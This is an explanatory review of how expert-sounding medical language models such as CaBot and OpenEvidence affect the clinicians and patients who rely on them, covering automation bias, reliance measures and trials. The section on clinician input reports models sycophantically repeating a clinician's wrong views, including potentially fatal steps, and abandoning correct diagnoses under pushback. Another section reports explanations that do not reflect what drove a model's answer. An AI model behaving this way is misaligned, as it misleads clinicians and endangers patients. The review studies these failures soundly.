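# How language models that imitate expert clinicians affect the people who rely on them

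## Medical models that write like expert clinicians, and who uses them

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce similar text. Many doctors, medical students and patients now ask medical questions of chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT. The answers read much like a specialist's. They go through the conditions that could explain the symptoms, weigh the findings for and against each, cite journals and recommend what to do next. For most developers, this expert manner is one goal among many, but the Harvard Medical School researchers who built a system named Dr. CaBot made it their main aim.

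CaBot imitates the expert who argues a diagnosis at a case conference. Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, made these conferences part of the training of Harvard's medical students in 1900, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed them since 1923. Caruso describes the format in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*. The patient's doctors present a difficult case to colleagues and an expert who had no part in the case. The expert then argues for a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings, and gives reasons for and against each. The patient's doctors reveal the answer only afterwards.

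Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, explain how CaBot takes the expert's role. It runs on o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and starts from the same case presentation that the human expert gets. The system finds the two cases most like the new one among more than 6,000 earlier conferences, and gives o3 the experts' arguments from those conferences as examples, with an instruction to reproduce their style. The model then makes up to 25 searches of about 1.6 million abstracts from 204 high-impact journals, and each search returns five articles. It uses this material to write an argued differential diagnosis with citations. The system then turns the text into slides and a script that a synthetic voice reads aloud.

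Much of the work went into style. The prompts discourage bullet points and closing summaries because the journal's published discussions have neither. For the narration, the team told the model to explain where its argument was going, as lecturers do, and to say "uh" and "um". These features carry no medical information, but according to Arjun Manrai, who leads the project, "the realness of the narrated presentation seems to connect with physicians".

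To test the imitation, Buckley and colleagues gave five hospital doctors (two senior physicians and three residents, who are still in specialist training) pairs of texts on the same case, one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert, without saying which was which. The doctors read 31 pairs and correctly identified the source of 16 of the 62 texts, or 26%, when guessing would have got about half right. They usually attributed CaBot's text to the human expert and the expert's text to CaBot. One doctor found "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the human expert's. Labelling one text in a pair in effect labels the other, so the sample is closer to 31 judgements than 62, but eight correct out of 31 is still clearly below chance.

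Still blind to the source, the doctors also scored both texts from 1 to 5 for 22 of the cases. They rated the overall quality of the differential diagnosis, the justification of each item, the citations, and how well the text would engage a learner. CaBot scored higher on all four.

These scores rate CaBot's writing, but Buckley and colleagues think a system that shows its reasoning could also "increase performance and build physician trust". They cite experiments in which doctors gained little from a model that gave them only a final diagnosis, and psychological studies suggesting that people diagnose better together when they can see each other's reasoning. They did not test whether CaBot improves performance or builds trust. No doctor in the study made a decision with its help, so it remains open whether the extra trust would go mainly to CaBot's correct arguments or equally to all of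 them.

In October 2025 the journal printed side by side two discussions of a 36-year-old man with sepsis, one by CaBot and one by Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a well-known diagnostician. CaBot's was the first AI diagnosis in the series. According to NEJM Clinician, a sister publication, neither CaBot nor Dhaliwal had access to the other's reasoning, and the editors left in any errors CaBot made so that readers could judge them. Caruso reports that the two reached comparable diagnoses in different ways. CaBot's makers offer it for teaching and research and do not consider it ready for clinical use.

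### How a model comes to sound like a clinician

CaBot's makers adjusted its style by hand, but most of that style was already present in o3. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection that includes textbooks, journal articles, treatment guidelines and case reports. To predict such text well, the model has to reproduce its vocabulary, order of argument and cautious phrasing. It then tends to answer questions written in clinical language in the same style.

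Tuning comes next. People score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. For medical questions, the scorers are often doctors. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes work with hundreds of physicians, who help write realistic scenarios and detailed scoring guides covering accuracy, safety and communication. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company. Feedback like this can improve the substance of the answers, but it probably rewards style too, because a reader can see at once whether an answer is clear but needs much longer to check whether a dose is right. In an interview for Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi similarly said that more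 fluent and conversational models start with an advantage in tests where doctors rate whole answers.

Finally, a company or user tells the model which role to play, either in one sentence ("you are an experienced cardiologist") or, as with CaBot, by giving it sample texts and telling it to match them. A one-sentence instruction changes the model's voice immediately but adds no medical knowledge.

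### Sounding expert and being right

The training that teaches a model to write like an expert clinician also teaches it a great deal of correct medicine, so expert-sounding prose and correct content usually occur together. But the prose does not get worse when an answer is wrong. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes medication errors that University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found in OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. The errors included a dangerously high dose and misread research. The same day, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's Darwin model had answered every question correctly on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. Both reports can be true because an exam question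 comes with a short list of answers, one of them correct, and a doctor's question about a dose usually does not.

CaBot's own results show a similar gap between the polish of its writing and the quality of its content. Buckley and colleagues took 659 clinical claims from published conferences, removed the citations and asked for the missing source. CaBot had the right paper among its first ten suggestions 54% of the time, twice the rate of o3 without the search tool. Another paper might support the same claim, so CaBot's citations are usable more often than that. The researchers also gave CaBot, now running on the newer GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients whom earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. It named the specific diagnosis or gene in 64% of cases. In a subset of 26 letters that did not already mention the diagnosis, it did so in 31%, which is still remarkable for patients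 this hard to diagnose.

With those cautions, current models are often right, and they do better than doctors on many written tests. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) summarises a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, choosing tests and managing cases. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Thomas Buckley, who worked on that study and on CaBot, told reporters that the model's diagnoses on the journal's conference cases were close to optimal. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, the company's collection of hard clinical conversations,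 while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

A medical label is a poor guide to which model is best. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a reference work that doctors have consulted for decades. They repeated the comparison with newer models for *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Both companies criticized the study. OpenEvidence objected that the general models had seen the public test questions in training, and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stood by their results. The objection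 about training does not apply to the part of the study in which doctors rated answers to 100 real clinical questions without knowing which model wrote them. The general models won there too, though Ghassemi's remark about fluency does apply to those ratings. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, but OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. The ranking is therefore unsettled, but the scores are high enough that a doctor who ignored every model would miss a lot of good advice.

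### Who uses them

The best evidence on practising clinicians comes from OpenEvidence, an AI chatbot. Any US clinician with a federal provider number can use it free, and advertisements from drug and device companies pay for it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study in *JAMA* which found that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that the study covered 952,008 clinicians, who had sent about 271 million questions, and that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study counted 556,200 physicians, but the company had told NBC News in May that about 650,000 used the service, so its publicity figures deserve some caution.

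A third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. Most published tests of medical models measure diagnosis or exam performance, as the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out, so the most common use is among the least studied. Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own, where they are least able to spot a bad answer. The share of such questions ranged by specialty from 35% to 88%, with emergency medicine the highest, according to Nonalgorithmic. The *JAMA* study did not measure whether the answers were correct or what happened to the patients.

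OpenAI also has products for the same people. Since April 2026 it has offered ChatGPT for Clinicians free to US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. It also has a version for organisations, and in November 2026 it added agents that operate other healthcare software, according to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. OpenAI says millions of clinicians worldwide use ChatGPT every week (Optometry Times, 2026). Some doctors switch between products. Adam Rodman, one of CaBot's authors, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model.

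Surveys give a broader but vaguer picture. The American Medical Association polled nearly 1,700 physicians in 2026, and 81% said they use AI in their work, more than double the share in 2023. Much of this use is paperwork. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 39% use it to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and only 17% for help with diagnosis.

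Trainees are harder to count because they often appear in the figures as ordinary doctors. In the *JAMA* study, residents and fellows used OpenEvidence 1.84 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Physicians within ten years of graduation had a ratio of 2.54, the highest of any career stage. So the heaviest users are doctors who are still developing their clinical judgement or have only recently developed it.

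Patients are by far the largest group. In January 2026, more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT for health information, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). In July, OpenAI put the weekly number at more than 300 million, though comparing a daily count with a weekly one reveals little about growth. Not all of this use is for medical advice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts nearly two million messages a week about health insurance alone. Since July, US users have been able to connect their medical records and phone data, so ChatGPT can, for instance, compare a new blood test with earlier ones. At that launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so two patients who both asked ChatGPT may have used quite different models.

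### The terms

Researchers who study how people use a machine's advice distinguish between several things that people commonly call "trusting AI". The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even against one's own knowledge or other evidence | A doctor knows that the patient is allergic to penicillin and still signs the model's suggestion of amoxicillin, a penicillin |
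| Overtrust | An attitude: believing a model to be more reliable than it is | A doctor hears of a perfect exam score and assumes that the model never gets a dose wrong |
| Over-reliance | A behaviour: following a model's advice when it is wrong | The model blames chest pain on acid reflux, and the doctor sends home a patient who is having a heart attack |
| Under-reliance | A behaviour: rejecting a model's advice when it is right | The model correctly suggests a blood clot in the lung, and the doctor treats for pneumonia |
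| Deskilling | Losing a skill one had, through lack of unaided practice | After years of reading X-rays with software, a radiologist misses fractures on the day it fails |
| Never-skilling | Failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training | A resident who has always started from a model's list of diagnoses cannot draw one up alone |
| Vignette | A short written patient case used in a study in place of a real patient | "A 58-year-old woman has had a fever for two weeks and has a new heart murmur", followed by test results and a request for a diagnosis |

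Overtrust and over-reliance can occur separately. A doctor may think far too highly of a model but never follow a wrong answer because the model happened to be right all week, while a doctor who distrusts it may still follow a wrong answer at the end of a night shift. Over-reliance is also not always a sign of automation bias. The doctor may have checked a wrong answer properly and still accepted it because it fitted everything that anyone could have known at the time.

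Doctors worried about never-skilling well before language models. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner quotes, recalls worrying that colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he says, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. It is less clear whether diagnosis will go the same way, because doctors need some diagnostic skill of their own to notice a model's mistakes.

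Researchers must know the right answer to count over-reliance and under-reliance. On a hospital ward it may emerge weeks later or never, which is one reason so many experiments use vignettes. Knowing the answer also lets researchers compute rates such as relative AI reliance, which tracks how often people rightly switch to the model's answer, and relative self-reliance, which tracks how often they rightly keep their own. Vignettes are less realistic, though, because somebody has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is a large part of a doctor's work on a ward.

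## Why expert-looking reasoning sways people, and how reliance is measured

A wrong answer from a language model usually reads as well as a right one, so readers need some other way to tell them apart. Engineers worked on this problem for autopilots and factory controls decades before chatbots existed. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call trust well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do, so overtrust and distrust are both mistakes. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

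Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in a system's ability. A doctor may judge a chatbot's average accuracy correctly and still trust its answers about obscure drug interactions, which are often wrong, as much as its answers about common pneumonia, which rarely are. Expert style probably harms resolution more than calibration. A human colleague's vague or halting answer is a useful warning, which is missing when a model writes every answer in the same assured prose.

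### What a reader makes of an argued answer

People need knowledge to argue fluently and in detail, so readers reasonably take fluency and detail as signs of competence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States questions together with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which have long been surpassed by newer models. They got between 50% and 63% of the selected questions right, but people thought they were more accurate than that. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further without making the answers more accurate.

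Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, so that uncertain answers opened with uncertain language. People overestimated the models less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers pay attention to tone, and it misleads them when it doesn't reflect how likely the answer is to be right. Most participants knew little about the subjects, though, and a cardiologist reading about a heart valve has much more knowledge to judge the answer by.

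If an explanation works mainly as a sign of competence, it should make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports something close to this. The effect of written explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance still rose by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, so the gain came from cases where the advice was correct.

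Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. For example, finding the way out of a maze is slow, but anyone can check whether a path drawn by an AI crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compared 29 published results on people who made decisions with AI explanations. The person and AI together clearly beat both the person alone and the AI alone in only five, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. Most of the others used highlights or lists of influential factors, which show what influenced the AI's answer but not whether it was right. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

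Checking an explanation also takes knowledge. A doctor who does not know how common a finding is in a disease cannot test the claim that it makes the disease likely. They can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, and a wrong explanation can still sound right. The same text should therefore help a specialist and mislead a novice. Clinicians who ask a chatbot about fields other than their own, as OpenEvidence's users often do, are closer to novices. Some claims take less knowledge to check than others. Anyone can look up a dose, but judging whether a pattern of fever favours one infection over another takes experience.

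People who could check an AI's reasoning may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance when the mazes were easy, but reduced it when they were harder, and reduced it more when the explanations took little effort to understand. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

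*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found users tend to believe plausible long explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. They may do this by reflex or as a sensible way to save effort. The maze results suggest that effort is at least part of the reason, since a pure reflex would not respond to money. This conflicts with the idea that people simply respond to signs of competence. For a doctor, checking a differential diagnosis and the argument for it can mean going back through the chart and opening the cited papers, which is nearly as much work as diagnosing the patient unaided. If people skip checking to save effort, many doctors will do so on a busy day, although the stakes are far higher than in a maze.

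*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report more reliance on the system, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less. The correlations were small, and they may only mean that sceptics are more likely to open the evidence.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, so it depends on order. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which explanations anchored people who had not yet formed their own view. Wrong advice should therefore mislead a doctor who opens the chatbot first more than one who has already settled on a diagnosis, even if both trust the model equally. A ranked list of diagnoses could weaken the effect by offering alternatives, but it could also anchor the doctor to the list, so that they never consider a condition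 missing from it.

### Reasons the model may not have used

A model's step-by-step explanation may not be a record of how it reached its answer, even though it looks like one. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six mostly small models, including GPT-4o mini and Google's MedGemma, on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

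One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and listed the baby's facial features among its reasons. It gave the same answer when the facial features were deleted, but a different answer when the heart defect was deleted.

The figure is low partly because a good diagnosis, whether a doctor's or a model's, rests on several findings and should hold when one is removed. This may also explain why correct answers depended on the named concepts less often (21%) than wrong answers did (40%), though Bolla and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that models take shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. They acknowledge that the test measures behaviour and cannot reveal a model's internal workings. Still, a doctor who reads "the facial features point to DiGeorge syndrome"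 will usually assume that the features affected the answer, even though they often did not.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important that the reader can check an explanation than that the explanation describes what drove the model's answer. People also reach conclusions by intuition and justify them later, and if the justification holds up, so does the conclusion. An explanation that doesn't describe what drove the answer is more of a problem for later patients. After ten good explanations, a doctor naturally expects the model to reason as well about the eleventh case, but such explanations are a poor basis for that expectation.

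### What long use does

Other effects build up over months or years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described them in the operators of automated industrial plants. One is that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked well for a long time. Even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list a machine's reliability and consistency, along with workload, among the things that affect how well people monitor it. Users of a better model will therefore probably catch a smaller share of its errors, even though it makes fewer. Parasuraman and Riley also describe the opposite failure, where false alarms lead people to neglect a useful system.

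The half-hour limit on attention applies to people watching a dial, so it does not carry over directly to a doctor questioning a chatbot. But Bainbridge also noticed that operators could copy readings into a log without taking in the numbers, and a doctor can likewise read a chatbot's answer without taking it in.

The other slow effect is loss of skill. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. The knowledge operators need for unusual situations also develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. The equivalents in medicine would be experienced doctors losing skills (deskilling) and trainees never acquiring them (never-skilling). This loss matters more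 because people usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear how human judgement could assess a decision it was not good enough to make. The maze is a partial answer, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A doctor who can confirm the model's suggestion with a blood test can supervise it, but Bainbridge's objection still applies when the only check is to think the whole case through again.

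### Two measures of reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people agree with right and wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that people may agree with an AI because they already had the same answer. So they ask each person to decide, show the advice, and ask for a second decision. They leave out cases where the first answer matched the advice and calculate two rates from the rest.

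Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to its answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their own answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. The shortfall from 100% measures under-reliance for RAIR and over-reliance for RSR. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance more broadly, as any acceptance of incorrect advice, even by people who were wrong before they saw it. Because researchers define over-reliance differently, figures from different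 studies are often not comparable.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 38.9% with the highlights and 29.6% without. RSR was 69.5% with them and 71.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy after advice was 56% with the highlights and 54% without, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

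Having to commit to an answer before seeing the model's gives people some protection against anchoring. RAIR and RSR from such experiments may therefore describe careful users better than they describe doctors who go straight to the chatbot.

### A worked example

A hypothetical doctor makes 1,000 decisions and gets 700 right without help. A model advises on every case, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, so it is right equally often whether the doctor is right or wrong. The doctor changes nothing when the two agree, and ends up wrong whenever both are wrong. RAIR and RSR are both 64%, close to the values that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured in 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

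Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. Of the 700 cases the doctor gets right, the model is also right in 560 and wrong in the other 140. The doctor keeps the correct answer in 64% of those 140, or 89.6. Of the 300 cases the doctor gets wrong, the model is right in 240, and the doctor switches to its answer in 64% of those, or 153.6. The doctor ends with 560 + 89.6 + 153.6 = 803.2 correct decisions, or about 80%. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger model.

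| Model right | Both right | Doctor right, model wrong: doctor keeps own answer | Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switches | Final correct decisions | Correct if the doctor always deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 350 | 224 of 350 | 96 of 150 | 670 (67%) | 500 |
| 80% | 560 | 89.6 of 140 | 153.6 of 240 | 803.2 (80%) | 800 |
| 95% | 665 | 22.4 of 35 | 182.4 of 285 | 869.8 (87%) | 950 |

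In general, if the doctor is right with probability d and the model with probability m, the final accuracy is dm + d(1 − m) × RSR + (1 − d)m × RAIR. With the numbers used here, this is 0.448 + 0.444m. The model helps the doctor if it is right more than about 57% of the time. Up to about 81%, the doctor and model together also do better than the model alone. Above that, the doctor would be more accurate by always following the model's advice.

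The doctor judges advice equally well in all three rows, but the resulting errors are very different. With the weakest model, over-reliance leads to 126 wrong decisions and under-reliance to 54. With the strongest, over-reliance leads to about 13 and under-reliance to about 103. Training doctors to be more sceptical of all advice would therefore help with the weakest model and do harm with the strongest. Even if the doctor stopped catching any of the strongest model's errors, as Bainbridge might expect, only 22 more decisions in 1,000 would go wrong. However, the example gives every error equal weight, and a few missed heart attacks could do more harm than a hundred unnecessary tests.

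Deferring to an AI can be sensible even when the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, follows the AI and happens to meet one of its rare errors, the usual measure counts this as over-reliance, even though following the AI was a reasonable choice. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by what the person could expect beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues likewise argue that when errors follow no detectable pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever of the person and the AI is right more often. Judging case by case helps only when people can recognise some of the errors.

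How much a model helps depends on its accuracy on the cases at hand, which a doctor rarely knows. High exam scores are a poor guide to that accuracy, as CaBot's much lower success with undiagnosed patients suggests. Unaided accuracy also differs between doctors and can change over time. If long use of a model lowered the doctor's unaided accuracy from 70% to 60%, the doctor's accuracy with the 80% model would fall from 80% to 76%, even though RAIR and RSR stayed the same.

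### When the doctor's mistake becomes the model's

The doctor's and the model's errors are seldom independent, since a patient with an unusual illness, for example, is hard for both. If the model were still right in 80% of all cases but in only 60% of those the doctor gets wrong, the doctor's final accuracy would be 79%.

Doctors can also make the overlap worse by telling the chatbot what they think before asking its opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect on eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the models did before answering. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series that CaBot imitates. They first asked each model for a differential diagnosis and next steps from the case alone, then added a clinician's views while still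 instructing the model to do its own analysis. The expert version of these views included the correct diagnosis, while the misleading version, meant to represent an inexperienced clinician, omitted it and proposed some harmful steps.

The models repeated much of what the clinician had written. When they were given the expert's list, 93.5% of runs shared at least three diagnoses with it, compared with 65.8% when they were not. The expert's views raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models could copy it. The misleading views lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, from 2024, and did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, at its high reasoning setting. Clinicians had rated some of the harmful steps as potentially fatal.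 GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these in at least one run, and Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting repeated 11.1%.

Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with language models about diagnoses, and found that the models that better resisted wrong arguments also rejected more valid corrections. GPT-4o dropped a wrong diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the right one, but it also dropped a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering dropped a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28% of cases.

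Lopez and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, but the worked example can give a rough idea of what a doctor would then decide. If the 80% model is right 95% of the time after the doctor types in a correct view and 75% of the time after a mistaken one, the 5-point fall is close to the average in the study. With the same RAIR and RSR, the doctor's final accuracy is 83%, slightly higher than with independent errors, because the model now contradicts fewer correct answers. If a mistaken view instead lowers the model's accuracy by 30 points, to 50%, as with GPT-4o, the doctor's final accuracy is 78%. The model would still be right in 815 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 800 when it worked alone, so a hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would see an improvement.

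The larger fall also raises the number of cases in which doctor and model are both wrong, from 60 to 150. In many of these, the model will have repeated the doctor's mistake and presented it as an independent analysis. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so the doctor is unlikely to check the analysis carefully.

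Lopez and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the models by having the clinician admit to being unsure. For models that readily conform, they also suggest that clinicians ask for the model's opinion before sharing their own. This keeps a clinician's mistake from influencing the model's answer, but the clinician may then anchor on that answer unless they have already written down a diagnosis and kept it out of the prompt.

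## Randomized trials with doctors working on written cases

Lopez and colleagues worked with simulated clinicians. Researchers studying how real doctors use a model's advice have mostly given them written cases, in two kinds of trial. In an access trial, only some of the doctors can consult a language model, and the researchers compare the two groups' answers to measure whether the model helps overall, with its ordinary mistakes included. In a planted-error trial, every doctor gets a model's advice, and the researchers put deliberate mistakes in some of it to measure how much a mistake worsens doctors' answers. Doctors could do badly in a planted-error trial and still be better off with the model than without it.

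### Doctors with and without a model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Some could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, alongside their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) ran from −4 to 8 points, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

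GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, anchored on their own first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. A doctor who wrote a poor prompt may never have seen a correct suggestion to dismiss. The doctors with GPT-4 spent no longer on a case than the others (519 seconds on average, compared with 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*), so they probably did not question GPT-4 at length.

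Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, found a clearer benefit for decisions about treatment and testing, which often have no single right answer. A 2 cm lung nodule found by chance may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only for repeat scans if the patient has little time to live. The 92 physicians worked on up to five cases and received the information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

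The graders in the treatment trial gave points for good answers without deducting any for bad ones, which favours doctors who write more. Adjusting for answer length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points. That adjustment may be too strict, because a useful suggestion from the model also makes an answer longer. Separate ratings of possible harm differed little, with severe harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case.

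The treatment trial included some diagnostic questions, and doctors with GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher on those too. The two trials therefore do not establish that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists four possible reasons for the different results: the type of task, the information available, the scoring and the way doctors used the model.

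### Asking the model first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap between GPT-4 and the doctors who used it. They used the same cases as the 2024 diagnosis trial and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case independently, set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw GPT-4's analysis before they gave their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could revise their answers afterwards.

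Doctors who saw the model's answers first averaged 85%. Those who first answered with ordinary references averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's answers. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not measurably different from either group's score with the model. The second group might have improved a little just by looking at the case again. Comparing the first group's 85% with the second group's initial 75% avoids this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned different doctors to each group.

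Everett and colleagues credit their instructions for the improvement on the 2024 trial, because GPT-4 alone and doctors with ordinary references scored about the same in both trials. However, they had no group that used ordinary ChatGPT. Their doctors were also more familiar with generative AI; about 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, which alone may explain much of the gain if poor prompts were the problem in 2023.

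The order made little difference to the overall score. Doctors who consulted GPT-4 before making their own diagnoses scored 3.0 points higher than those who consulted it afterwards, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, in a trial large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher. One likely reason is that GPT-4's second opinions were less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the prompt and 3% of the time when they were not, although it was instructed to disregard them. Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Everett and colleagues did not test whether keeping the doctor's diagnoses out of the prompt would help.

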